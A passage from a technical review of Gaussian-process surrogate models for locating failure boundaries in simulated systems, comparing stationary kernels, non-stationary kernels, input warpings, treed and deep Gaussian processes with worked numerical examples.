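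The problem is milder in a search for failures, because rules such as $U$ also use the predicted score. But a point 0.05 from a lone test has the same error bar whether that test is beside the drop or in the middle of a plateau.

**Bunched tests can produce false confidence far away.** Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, show that this is especially bad for the squared-exponential kernel. It assumes that the score is so smooth that its values in any small neighbourhood determine it everywhere. A cluster of tests effectively measures the score's slope, curvature and higher derivatives, which the surrogate then extrapolates. With one input and unit variance, $m$ noiseless tests bunched very tightly around a point leave a variance of

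$$\sigma^2(r) = 1 - e^{-r^2}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{r^{2k}}{k!}$$

at a distance of $r$ length-scales. Ten such tests bring the standard deviation two length-scales away down to 0.09. With a Matérn 3/2 kernel it would still be 0.98.

In a two-dimensional example, Karvonen and Oates placed all the tests in one corner of a square. The squared-exponential variance was practically zero well outside that corner, while the Matérn variances rose quickly with distance. They argue that re-estimating the length-scale doesn't fix this. The effect is weaker in practice because most software adds a small artificial noise term to stabilise the kernel matrix, which becomes nearly impossible to invert. Karvonen and Oates consider this a poor reason to change the model. Yeh used the squared-exponential kernel in the runs where tests clustered around one point and the rest of the failure region was wrongly predicted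 to be safe. The kernel may have contributed, but Yeh didn't compare it with another.

**Overshoot can hide real failures or create false ones.** A smooth curve forced through an abrupt change tends to overshoot and oscillate, which is called the Gibbs phenomenon. *Shape-Driven Interpolation with Discontinuous Kernels* (2019) notes that it also affects interpolation with radial basis functions, and the predicted mean of a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel has that form. The oscillations grow with the size of the jump, so they do the most harm when scores are far from zero on one side of the boundary and close to zero on the other.

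Suppose the system scores 5 below $x = 0.5$ and −0.1 above it, where a negative score is a failure. Tests at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 return 5, −0.1 and −0.1. We use a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.3 and fit the variance by maximum likelihood. The predicted score at 0.9 is then 1.32, with a standard deviation of 1.01. The true score is −0.1, so 0.9 is false-safe, a failure point with a predicted failure chance of only 10%. If we reverse all the signs, the surrogate instead predicts failure in a region where the system is safe.

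### Four meanings of "sharp"

Engineers call several different things a sharp boundary, and a stationary kernel copes with some of them much better than others.

A **steep score** falls quickly through zero but has no break. It causes trouble when it is steep in one place and flat elsewhere. Steepness alone is harmless, because multiplying every score by ten and refitting the variance leaves the boundary and all the failure probabilities unchanged. Even when the steepness is uneven, the surrogate can badly misjudge the height and slope of the drop and still get the sign right, as long as there are tests close to both sides. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) tested a simulated dam break with four inputs, where the score changed steeply between two kinds of water flow. Gaussian-process regression had difficulty reaching acceptable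 accuracy within 200 simulations.

The score has no slope at a **jump**. Betti and colleagues point out that there may be no input where the score equals the threshold, even though the boundary is well defined. The surrogate's predicted score is continuous, so it has to cross the threshold somewhere between a passing test and a failing one. With one input, that is good enough for locating the boundary. Starting from tests at 0.4 and 0.6, repeatedly testing the midpoint narrows the gap to less than 0.001 after eight more tests. With several inputs, the boundary is a surface, and the search has to narrow the gap all along it.

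Betti and colleagues tested surrogates on two simulators whose outputs jump, using up to 250 simulations and 200 different starting sets for each. They scored each surrogate by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. The first simulator had three inputs; it rolled a ball across two wells and recorded where it came to rest. The Gaussian process did well on it with few tests but never reached an F1 of 0.97. The second simulator modelled a genetic switch with four inputs, and the Gaussian process never reached 0.95 from any starting set. Classifiers, which model only the pass/fail label, did better on both. An F1 just below 0.95 may be adequate for a rough map of where a system fails, but it is poor support for a safety claim if it means missing one failing input in twenty.

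An **intricate boundary** has many bends, but the score around it may be smooth. Betti and colleagues used boundaries such as $x_2 = 0.05 + x_1 + 0.3\sin(4\pi x_1)$ to compare ways of choosing tests for classifiers. They note that regression could solve these problems more efficiently because the underlying score is smooth. A stationary kernel suits such a boundary if the bends are about equally tight everywhere, though the surrogate still needs enough tests to resolve each bend. On the most winding boundary, random tests beat all the active strategies at first because the early estimates of the boundary were too crude to guide the search.

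No stationary kernel helps to find a tiny, isolated failure region surrounded by safe inputs with flat scores. A long length-scale lowers the surrogate's uncertainty between tests without evidence to justify it. A short one leaves uncertainty high everywhere between tests, so the search becomes a slow, even sweep of the space. The region is easier to find if the score dips gradually around it and the length-scale is no longer than the width of the dip.

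### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians have studied fitting a Gaussian process to a function that is rougher than its kernel implies. Their results are fairly reassuring in the long run, but they mostly depend on conditions that active learning violates.

*Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021) shows that regression with a Matérn kernel that is too smooth can still converge to the true function at a known rate if the tests are spread almost uniformly. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (2020) gives related results for the predicted mean. Neither result implies that the error bars are right. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) cites several reports that the confidence intervals often miss the true value more than they should.

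*Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on this overconfidence. If we fit the kernel's variance by maximum likelihood, a function rougher than expected increases the fitted variance, which widens the error bars. With $N$ tests, the error bars can then shrink faster than the true error by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{N}$. The paper calls this "slow" overconfidence, though $\sqrt{N}$ is already 10 after 100 tests. The overconfidence can be much worse if the variance is fixed. The result again requires evenly spread tests, and it covers fitting only the variance, with the length-scale held fixed.

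The theory of fitted length-scales is less developed. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* gives lower bounds on the fitted length-scale for the squared-exponential kernel, but only for very smooth functions of one input. For the smoothest of these, the fitted length-scale grows without limit as the number of tests $n$ increases, at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. This is consistent with the pattern of length-scales increasing with more tests where the function is flat, but the theorem does not cover functions with a jump.

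*Posterior Convergence of Gaussian and General Stochastic Process Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2018) shows that predictions from noisy tests still converge, in an average sense, on the best available ones when the function is smooth except for jumps at a countable number of points. The theorem covers problems with one input, where the failure boundary is a single point, but not those with two, where it is a curve containing uncountably many points. Convergence on average is also a weak guarantee when failures are rare, because predictions can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the small region where the system fails.

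### Three cheap remedies

**Use a rougher kernel.** This is the easiest change and probably the most worthwhile. Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn 3/2 or 5/2 as a default when the engineer knows little about the function. We can repeat the two-test example with each kernel:

| Kernel | Prediction at 0.2, length-scale 0.3 | Chance of failure, length-scale 0.3 | Chance of failure, length-scale 0.1 |
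|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 1.96 ± 0.46 | 0.001% | 44% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 1.38 ± 0.64 | 1.5% | 44% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 1.09 ± 0.71 | 6% | 44% |
| Matérn 1/2 | 0.51 ± 0.86 | 27% | 45% |

Rougher kernels overshoot less and remove most of the unjustified certainty. With Matérn 1/2, the false-safe input in the three-test example gets a predicted score of −0.07, which has the correct sign, but its predicted chance of failure is only about 51%, so the surrogate leaves it almost completely uncertain whether the input fails. None of the kernels helps when the length-scale is too short, and with a rough kernel each test in a flat region provides less information. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues, 2019) fitted a Matérn 3/2 surrogate to a step from −1 to +1. The surrogate failed to capture the step and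 also predicted the flat parts poorly. Betti and colleagues' procedure re-tuned the roughness of the Matérn kernel after every batch of tests, but their surrogates still fell short on both jumps.

Instead of choosing one length-scale, we can average the predictions from many, weighting each by how well it explains the scores. In the two-test example, the scores are about 29 times as likely under a length-scale of 0.1 as under 0.3. If these were the only two candidates and equally plausible beforehand, the averaged chance of failure at 0.2 would be 42%. Averaging protects against a single overconfident fit, which matters most when there are few tests. Sauer and colleagues found that it also stopped their surrogate from overfitting the flat part of the function and spread its tests more evenly, but it still didn't concentrate them in the wiggly part. Each surrogate in the average has one length-scale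 for the whole space, whereas the function needs a short one in some places and a long one in others. That requires a non-stationary kernel.

We can **clip or transform the score** $g$ because only its sign has to be right, and any increasing function that maps zero to zero preserves the sign. Clipping limits scores to a fixed range. In the three-test example, clipping at ±0.1 changes the results from 5, −0.1 and −0.1 to 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. With no other change to the surrogate or the tests, the prediction at 0.9 becomes −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the predicted chance of failure there rises from 10% to 87%.

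Clipping the score can't remove a jump, because the scores on the two sides still have opposite signs. A low limit may also flatten the slope that would have led the search to a failure region, and an extremely low one leaves only pass or fail. Clipping puts a kink in the score wherever it begins, which creates some of the unevenness that a stationary kernel handles badly.

*Relaxed Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Petit, 2022) describes a more careful version. The engineer picks the range of scores that matters, and the surrogate has to match results inside that range exactly. For a result outside the range, the prediction only has to fall outside it on the same side. If the range were −1 to 1 and a test returned 5, the prediction there could be whichever value of at least 1 made the whole function smoothest. Petit developed the method to search for the minimum of a function, and reports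 better predictions in the chosen range, especially when a stationary kernel fits the function poorly. It should also suit a search for failures, where the range that matters lies around zero.

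## How do non-stationary kernels and input warpings work?

A non-stationary kernel can keep scores correlated over long distances where they barely change, and over only short distances where they change quickly. *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth, Cooper and Gramacy, 2023) sorts the main methods into three groups. Some let the kernel's parameters vary with position. Some divide the input space and fit a separate Gaussian process to each part. Others warp the inputs, stretching some areas and squeezing others before applying a stationary kernel.

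We can compare them by changing the two-test example slightly. The score is now +1 up to $x = 0.45$, falls in a straight line to −1 at 0.55, and stays there. Tests at 0.4 and 0.6 still return +1 and −1, and we again want to predict the score at 0.2. The inputs 0.2 and 0.4 are as far apart as 0.4 and 0.6, but the score is constant between the first two and drops between the second two. A good model would therefore give the first pair a high correlation and the second a low one. A stationary squared-exponential kernel has to give both pairs the same correlation, which is 0.80 with a length-scale of 0.3 and 0.14 with a length-scale of 0.1.

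### Length-scales that vary with position

Mark Gibbs derived the best-known kernel of this kind in a 1997 thesis. It replaces the constant $\ell$ with a function $\ell(x)$. With one input, it is

$$k(x,x') = s^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right)$$

Any positive function $\ell(x)$ gives a valid kernel, and a constant $\ell(x)$ gives the squared-exponential kernel. The square-root factor equals 1 when the two length-scales are equal and shrinks as they diverge.

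That factor causes trouble where the length-scale changes suddenly. In an example from *Anomaly Detection and Removal Using Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes* (2015), the length-scale falls from 35 to 15 at $x = 130$. By the formula, two inputs on opposite sides of 130 have a correlation of at most 0.85, however close together they are. The predictions become uncertain there, and functions drawn from the model can be discontinuous.

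A less obvious problem for failure testing is that the formula uses the length-scales at the two inputs but not at the points between them. Suppose we set $\ell(x)$ to 0.3 everywhere except inside the drop, where it is very short. The short length-scale only affects inputs inside the drop, so the correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 is still 0.80, and the prediction at 0.2 is still 1.96 with a standard deviation of 0.46, as with the stationary kernel.

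Mohammadi and colleagues get around this with an S-shaped $\ell(x)$ that is long on one side of a jump and short on the other. With a length-scale of 0.3 on the safe side and 0.03 on the failing side, the correlation between inputs 0.4 and 0.6 falls to 0.29. However, the model then treats the failing side as highly variable although it is flat, which could waste tests there. *AK* (2022) handles the two requirements separately. Its "attentive kernel" gives each input a set of weights over several fixed length-scales. A second mechanism selects which tests may influence each prediction, so it can directly break the correlation between two areas.

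Paciorek and Schervish (2003), in *Nonstationary Covariance Functions for Gaussian Process Regression*, generalise the Gibbs kernel to several inputs and to other stationary kernels, including the Matérn family. They attach a matrix $\Sigma(x)$ to every input, which sets the length-scales there and the directions in which they apply. If $R$ is the stationary correlation function, the new correlation is

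$$\frac{|\Sigma(x)|^{1/4}\,|\Sigma(x')|^{1/4}}{\left|\bar\Sigma\right|^{1/2}}\;R\left(\sqrt{(x-x')^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-x')}\right), \qquad \bar\Sigma = \frac{\Sigma(x)+\Sigma(x')}{2}$$

Estimating $\Sigma(x)$ is the hard part. Paciorek and Schervish build it from several unknown functions, each with its own Gaussian-process prior, and sample them all by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The number of functions grows from 4 with two inputs to 19 with five, and Paciorek and Schervish consider the approach probably infeasible beyond about five inputs. It also did poorly on a function with a sharp jump, which they attribute partly to requiring $\Sigma(x)$ to vary smoothly.

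More recent versions are simpler. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) describes a Gibbs kernel with one length-scale function per input dimension, each modelled by an auxiliary Gaussian process. In *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters* (2025), a neural network computes the kernel's parameters at each input point. Ready-made software is scarce. Booth, Cooper and Gramacy list two R packages for non-stationary kernels, and both accept only two-dimensional inputs.

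The *neural network kernel* takes a different approach. It is the covariance of a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random weights, so despite its name there is no network to train. Mohammadi and colleagues shift its centre to an unknown location $\tau$:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{2s^2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{2\,\tilde x^\top \Sigma\,\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\,\tilde x^\top \Sigma\,\tilde x)(1+2\,\tilde x'^\top \Sigma\,\tilde x')}}\right), \qquad \tilde x = (1,\, x-\tau)$$

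Here $\Sigma$ is a constant diagonal matrix. Functions drawn from this kernel change near $\tau$ and level off on both sides. With $\tau = 0.5$ and diagonal entries of 1 and 2,500, the correlation between function values is 0.96 for inputs 0.2 and 0.4, and −0.82 for inputs 0.4 and 0.6. Using this kernel therefore assumes a step at $\tau$, which suits our example very well but would be much less suitable for a system with several drops.

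### Cutting the input space into parts

A partition model assumes that scores in different parts are unrelated:

$$k(x,x') = \begin{cases} k_i(x,x') & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ are both in part } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each $k_i$ is a stationary kernel with its own parameters. If we cut our example at 0.5 and use a length-scale of 0.3 on both sides, the test at 0.6 has no effect on the prediction at 0.2, which becomes 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60. Any cut between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same result.

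The *treed Gaussian process*, which Gramacy and Lee introduced in 2008, learns where to cut the input space. Each cut splits one region in two at some value of a single input. In Booth, Cooper and Gramacy's example, a simulated rocket booster glides back to Earth, and its lift changes abruptly near the speed of sound. A typical tree cuts first at Mach 1.45 and then cuts the region below that speed at an angle of attack of 10. The method samples many trees by Markov chain Monte Carlo and averages their predictions to account for uncertainty about the cuts.

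Cutting the input space into parts can make each fit faster, because fitting four parts of 100 tests takes about a sixteenth of the time of fitting all 400 together. But sampling the trees takes extra time, and each part has fewer tests from which to estimate its parameters. A treed model also can't use information from one part in another. Booth, Cooper and Gramacy show this on noise-free data where the model has to estimate the noise level. A flat area makes it obvious that there is no noise, but the model can't use this when it fits the wiggly area next to it.

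The treed model needs many cuts to approximate a diagonal boundary because its cuts run parallel to the axes. If a unit square fails where $x_2 > x_1$, a staircase of 25 equal steps requires about 50 rectangles and still puts 1% of the square on the wrong side. With 100 tests, each rectangle would get about two on average. In 2023, Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer extended the treed model with hierarchical-hyperplane kernels, which allow slanted cuts. One slanted cut would match this boundary exactly, but a curved boundary would still take several.

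A *local* Gaussian process avoids a fixed partition by fitting a new small model for each prediction, using only nearby tests. Near a jump, some of those tests lie on the other side from the point being predicted. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where many of the 50 nearest tests are from across the jump, and at most the nearest 13 are all on the same side as the point.

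The *jump Gaussian process*, from *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021), addresses this by giving each nearby test a hidden label for its side of the jump. It estimates the labels and the local model together, which Flowers and colleagues consider effective but complex. Their modular version separates the steps:

1. Group the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, ignoring the inputs.
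2. Fit a classifier that predicts the probability $p(x)$ that input $x$ belongs to the high cluster.
3. Add $p(x)$ to the list of inputs.
4. Fit a local Gaussian process for each prediction, choosing the number of neighbours that best predicts the closest existing test.

The third step pushes the two sides apart. In our example, $p(x)$ is close to 1 at 0.4 and close to 0 at 0.6. If the extra input has a length-scale of 0.5, it multiplies the correlation between these two points by 0.14, reducing it to 0.11. It barely affects the correlation between points on the same side.

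The method assumes exactly two levels, and the clustering needs a clear gap between them. In the paper's introductory example, the score jumps by 10 but otherwise varies between −1 and 1. If a system's score declines gradually to 0.1 and then jumps to −0.1, the clusters may not match the two sides of the jump. *Learning non-stationary and discontinuous functions using clustering, classification and Gaussian process modelling* (2022) applies a similar method to simulators whose behaviour changes suddenly, such as a structure that snaps from one shape to another. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) develops a local model for discontinuous functions that is meant to scale to many inputs.

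### Warping the inputs

A warping is a function $w$ that moves every input to a new position, where a stationary kernel $k$ applies:

$$k_w(x,x') = k(w(x), w(x'))$$

Warping the inputs with a fixed function $w$ always gives a valid Gaussian process. *TagBO* (2026) proves this by noting that the scores at any finite set of inputs are the original process's values at the warped inputs, so they are jointly normal.

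For our example, we can stretch the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 to five times its width:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le 0.45\\ 0.45 + 5(x-0.45) & 0.45 < x < 0.55\\ x + 0.4 & x \ge 0.55\end{cases}$$

The inputs 0.2 and 0.4 stay where they are, so they are still 0.2 apart. The input 0.6 moves to 1.0, so its distance from 0.4 grows from 0.2 to 0.6. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.3, the correlations are

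$$e^{-0.2^2/(2 \times 0.3^2)} = 0.80 \quad\text{(flat pair)}, \qquad e^{-0.6^2/(2\times 0.3^2)} = 0.14 \quad\text{(pair across the drop)}$$

The pair in the flat region is correlated as it would be under a long length-scale, and the pair across the drop is correlated as it would be under a short one. The table compares the resulting predictions. All the non-stationary models use a length-scale of 0.3 outside the drop.

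| Model | Correlation, 0.2 and 0.4 | Correlation, 0.4 and 0.6 | Prediction at 0.2 | Chance of failure at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, length-scale 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.96 ± 0.46 | 0.001% |
| Stationary, length-scale 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 ± 0.99 | 44% |
| Gibbs, short only inside the drop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.96 ± 0.46 | 0.001% |
| Partition cut at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 ± 0.60 | 9% |
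| Warping | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.89 ± 0.59 | 7% |

The warping and the partition both remove the overshoot. The warping works where the Gibbs kernel doesn't because stretching the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 increases the distance between those two points. Over very short distances, a warping with slope $w'(x)$ behaves like a Gibbs kernel with a length-scale of $\ell/w'(x)$. *Kriging via variably scaled kernels* (2026) derives a similar local equivalence for kernels that add a function $\psi(x)$ as an extra input, with a length-scale of $\ell/\sqrt{1+\psi'(x)^2}$. In an experiment, these kernels quickly stopped resembling a Gibbs kernel as the distance grew.

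In practice, the engineer doesn't know where to stretch. *Fixed-form* warpings use a formula with a few parameters and fit these together with the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood. Snoek and co-workers popularised one in 2014, which rescales each input to run from 0 to 1 and then applies the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^x u^{\alpha-1}(1-u)^{\beta-1}\,du$$

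The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes $w(1) = 1$. The warping adds only two parameters per input and almost no computing time, but its range of shapes is limited. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 20$ stretches the centre about fivefold, as our example requires. It also squeezes the inputs from 0 to 0.3 into an interval less than 0.01 wide, so the surrogate treats their scores as practically identical. No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can stretch two separate interior regions, so a Beta warping would be poorly suited to an input with two distinct failure boundaries.

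*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels* (2026) rules out such extreme squeezing by requiring every slope to lie between $1/M$ and $M$ for some constant $M$. Its theoretical guarantee depends on a condition like this.

Warping each input separately also has trouble with diagonal boundaries. If failure begins where $x_1 = x_2$, the score drops somewhere along every value of $x_1$ and every value of $x_2$, so no interval of either input needs more stretching than another. No warping can represent scores that vary widely in one area and only slightly in another, because the prior variance $k_w(x,x)$ equals $s^2$ everywhere. *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters* notes this limit, and that warping cannot represent noise that varies across inputs either.

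### Deep kernel learning

*Deep kernel learning* warps the inputs with a neural network. The kernel is $k(h_\theta(x), h_\theta(x'))$, where $h_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. Training usually adjusts $\theta$ and the kernel parameters together to maximise the marginal likelihood. The network can bend the space in any direction, so it can follow a diagonal or curved boundary. It can also have more or fewer outputs than inputs, which makes the approach attractive for images and text.

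A neural-network warping can have far more weights than there are scores to fit them. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs has 2,802 weights, while a tester may have only 100 scores. Fitting chooses a single warping, and the error bars do not account for the possibility that it is wrong. Using a network already trained on a lot of other data reduces this problem, but the similarity it learned may have little to do with failure.

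*Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) describes a more cautious design for a different task, predicting whole probability distributions. A small network outputs a warping, a local variance and the length-scales of a Gibbs kernel. The warping is $x + 0.01\,h_\theta(x)$, so training starts very close to a stationary model and moves away from it only as needed to fit the data. The local variance also removes the limit on warpings described above.

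*Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) drops the kernel and trains a network to predict the quantiles of the output. A tester then doesn't have to choose a length-scale, but loses the exact formulas for updating a Gaussian process.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A two-layer deep Gaussian process treats the warping as unknown and averages over many possible ones. Schmidt and O'Hagan built the first in 2003, according to Booth, Cooper and Gramacy, and Damianou and Lawrence gave the method its name ten years later. The prior is

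$$w_j \sim \mathrm{GP}(0, k_w)\ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,q, \qquad g(x) = f(w_1(x),\dots,w_q(x)), \quad f \sim \mathrm{GP}(0, k_y)$$

Each $w_j$ is a random function of the original inputs, and together they form the *hidden layer*. The outer process $f$ uses a stationary kernel on the warped inputs. Sauer and colleagues recommend using as many hidden functions as there are inputs, so with two inputs and 100 tests, the hidden layer has 200 unknown values, two warped coordinates for each test.

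The posterior has no closed form, because the hidden values enter the outer kernel's matrix and its inverse. Sauer and colleagues sample them with *elliptical slice sampling*, an algorithm that Murray, Adams and MacKay published in 2010. Write $\mathbf{w}$ for the current values of one hidden function at the tested inputs. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a second set of values $\mathbf{v}$ from the prior, without using the scores.
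2. Draw a threshold at random between zero and the likelihood of the observed scores under $\mathbf{w}$.
3. Draw a random angle $\gamma$ and propose $\mathbf{w}^* = \mathbf{w}\cos\gamma + \mathbf{v}\sin\gamma$.
4. If the likelihood under $\mathbf{w}^*$ is above the threshold, accept it. Otherwise, narrow the range of angles towards zero and return to step 3.

Because $\cos^2\gamma + \sin^2\gamma = 1$, the sum of two independent draws from the prior, weighted by $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$, has the same distribution as a single draw. The proposal therefore preserves the prior, and the algorithm only needs to check the likelihood. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the proposal approaches the current values, so the algorithm always accepts a proposal eventually.

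This matters because many different warpings fit equally well. The outer kernel uses only distances, so reversing the sign of every hidden value doesn't change the fit. An angle near 180 degrees takes the sampler from one version to its mirror image in one step. Sauer and colleagues compared this with an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which makes small random changes and often rejects them. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler produced three very different warpings when started from three different places and run for 10,000 iterations each.

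The sampler produces thousands of warpings. For each sample $t$, the method computes the warped position of a new input $x$ and then applies the usual formulas to get a mean $\mu_t(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2_t(x)$. With $T$ samples, the combined prediction is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mu_t(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2(x) + \mathrm{Var}_t\left[\mu_t(x)\right]$$

The last term is the disagreement between warpings. Suppose half the samples predict 0.9 at some input and the other half predict −0.3, all with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined prediction is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.67, more than twice that of any single warping. Treating this as a normal distribution gives a 33% chance of failure. Averaging the chances from the separate warpings gives 42%, which is more accurate because the mixture has two peaks. Booth and colleagues use the simpler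 normal version to choose tests because they found that both calculations highlight the same areas.

*Variational* methods replace sampling with optimisation. They choose a simple family of distributions, often normal ones, and find the member closest to the true posterior. Most also summarise the data with a smaller set of artificial inputs, called *inducing points*. These methods were designed for large datasets. Booth, Cooper and Gramacy object to using them on simulators because the simple distribution cannot represent several equally good warpings, the error bars tend to be too narrow, and the inducing points can blur fine detail. They also find that the methods save little or no time. These objections are serious for a search for failures, which depends on error bars and fine detail. However, some of the same researchers developed the sampling method they prefer.

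### Computing time and overfitting

Each sampling iteration evaluates the likelihood several times, and each evaluation takes the usual cubic time. In simulated examples, Booth and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations for the first fit and 1,000 more after each added test. At that rate, adding 400 tests takes another 400,000 iterations, which is worthwhile only if the tests themselves are slow.

Booth, Cooper and Gramacy consider exact sampling impractical beyond several hundred tests. They recommend the *Vecchia approximation*, in which each score depends directly on only a small set of others, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests. Sauer and colleagues also halved the computing time on a satellite simulator with seven inputs by using three hidden functions instead of seven.

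The number of unknowns gives a rough idea of how easily each model can overfit. For two inputs and 100 noiseless tests, the counts are:

| Model | What the fit has to determine | Number of unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Variance and two length-scales | 3 |
| Beta warping | The same, plus two parameters per input | 7 |
| Treed, with one cut | Three parameters per part, plus the cut's input and position | 8 |
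| Gibbs, with a Gaussian process for each length-scale | Two length-scales at every test | 200 |
| Two-layer deep Gaussian process | Two hidden values at every test | 200 |
| Paciorek and Schervish | Four functions at every test | 400 |
| Deep kernel learning | Weights of the small network above | 2,802 |

The last four also have a few kernel parameters. The counts overstate how flexible the models with priors are, because a smooth prior ties neighbouring values together. Sauer and colleagues choose their prior to favour gentle warpings unless the scores support stronger ones. A third layer seems to add too much freedom. On Booth and colleagues' two-input plateau function, a three-layer model matched the two-layer one in the median run, did worse in the worst runs and took twice as long.

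Warpings can also fold the space so that distant inputs land close together. In a one-dimensional example from Sauer and colleagues, the function wiggles at both ends and is flat in the middle. The hidden layer bent the right end towards the left, and the search then ran the fewest tests at the right end, although the function wiggles there too. This is efficient if the two ends behave alike. In a search for failures, folding could make an untested area look safe because a distant area is safe. Forcing each $w_j$ to be monotonic prevents folding, but the version that Booth, Cooper and Gramacy cite has to warp each input separately.

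Most of these models reduce to the stationary one in a special case, such as when a tree has no cuts or a warping leaves every input in place. An engineer can therefore fit both and compare them on held-out tests. Booth and colleagues warn that a deep model may overfit if the score is stationary. They add that a stationary surrogate may be enough if the failure boundary is simple, even if the score behaves irregularly elsewhere.

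### Why a learned warping can't reveal an unseen failure region

We chose the warping in our example because we knew where the drop was. A surrogate has to infer this from scores, so it can learn to stretch an area only after tests there have returned different scores. Booth, Cooper and Gramacy likewise say that flexible models in general need enough data "in the right places". This is circular, because we wanted the warping to help us find those places.

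Mohammadi and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by centring their S-shaped length-scales and warpings on zero along a chosen axis, exactly where their test function jumps. They only had to estimate the shape, so their results show how well these kernels represent a jump whose location is known.

Learning the warping can even make an unseen failure region harder to find. Take the Matérn 1/2 kernel with one input, unit variance and zero mean. If two neighbouring tests have correlation $\rho$ and scores $y_1$ and $y_2$, the pair contributes

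$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) - \frac{(y_2-\rho y_1)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. For scores of +1 and −1, the best non-negative value of $\rho$ is zero, which means stretching the gap without limit. For two scores of +1, the contribution grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, which means squeezing the gap to nothing. Maximum likelihood with a completely free warping would therefore make the surrogate certain that everything between two equal passing scores is safe.

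In the earlier example of ten evenly spaced tests and one jump, adding two tests beside the jump shortened the single length-scale, which raised the estimated chance of failure midway between two passing tests from 0.25% to 14%. A warping could stretch the input only around the jump and leave the estimate in the flat parts at 0.25%. If it also squeezed the flat parts tenfold, as a slope limit of $M = 10$ would allow, the estimate there would fall to about 2 in $10^{19}$. This saves tests where the function really is flat. But if a narrow failure region lies between two passing tests, the warped surrogate could miss it, whereas the stationary surrogate would have stayed uncertain enough for a test to be placed there eventually.

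Averaging over warpings, as a deep Gaussian process does, makes the surrogate less overconfident. Some sampled warpings may stretch a gap between tested inputs, which makes the prediction there less certain. But passing scores on either side are not evidence for stretching that gap rather than another, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the prior.

If a treed model detects a drop at Mach 1 for one angle of attack, a cut there can extend to every other angle, including untested ones. Warping a single input has the same effect. This helps to extrapolate a known boundary, provided that the boundary runs parallel to the angle axis.

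Engineers can use information from outside the tests to choose a warping. For example, if they know that airflow changes at the speed of sound, they can stretch the inputs there before running any simulations. *Dimension Bridging for 3D RANS with Neural Network Accelerated Gaussian Functional Regression* (2026) builds its warping from the equations of fluid flow. In contrast, *Active Timepoint Selection for Learning Measure-Valued Trajectories* (2026) stretches time according to how far a biological process has moved between observations, so it can miss a brief change that reverses before the next observation.

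Without such knowledge, some tests have to go where nothing in the surrogate suggests a failure. Booth and colleagues generate candidates from the positions of earlier tests alone. They join the tests into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and place a candidate at the centre of each, with others near the edges of the space. They then pick at random from the Pareto front of pass/fail entropy and predicted standard deviation. The candidates fall in gaps between tests regardless of the surrogate's predictions, but the final choice still depends on its error bars, so a gap that the warping has squeezed can remain untested.

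## How much do non-stationary surrogates help in experiments?

Booth and colleagues ran the most direct tests of whether a deep Gaussian process locates failure boundaries better than a stationary one. They used two mathematical functions and a simulated aircraft wing section. Their main measure was *sensitivity*, the share of failing inputs that the surrogate labels as failing:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{failures labelled failing}}{\text{failures labelled failing} + \text{false-safe inputs}}$$

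The experiments measured sensitivity on held-out inputs spread evenly over the input space, so every failure counts equally, however rarely it would occur in use. Sensitivity also ignores false alarms, which matter a lot when failures are rare. If the failure probability $p$ is 0.0001 and a surrogate identifies every failure but mislabels 0.1% of safe inputs as failing, its estimate of $p$ will be about 11 times the true value.

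### The plateau function

The first function has two flat areas with a steep drop between them. With the sign changed so that negative scores are failures, it is

$$g(x) = 2\,\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\left(4 + 3\sum_{j} x_j\right)\right) - 1$$

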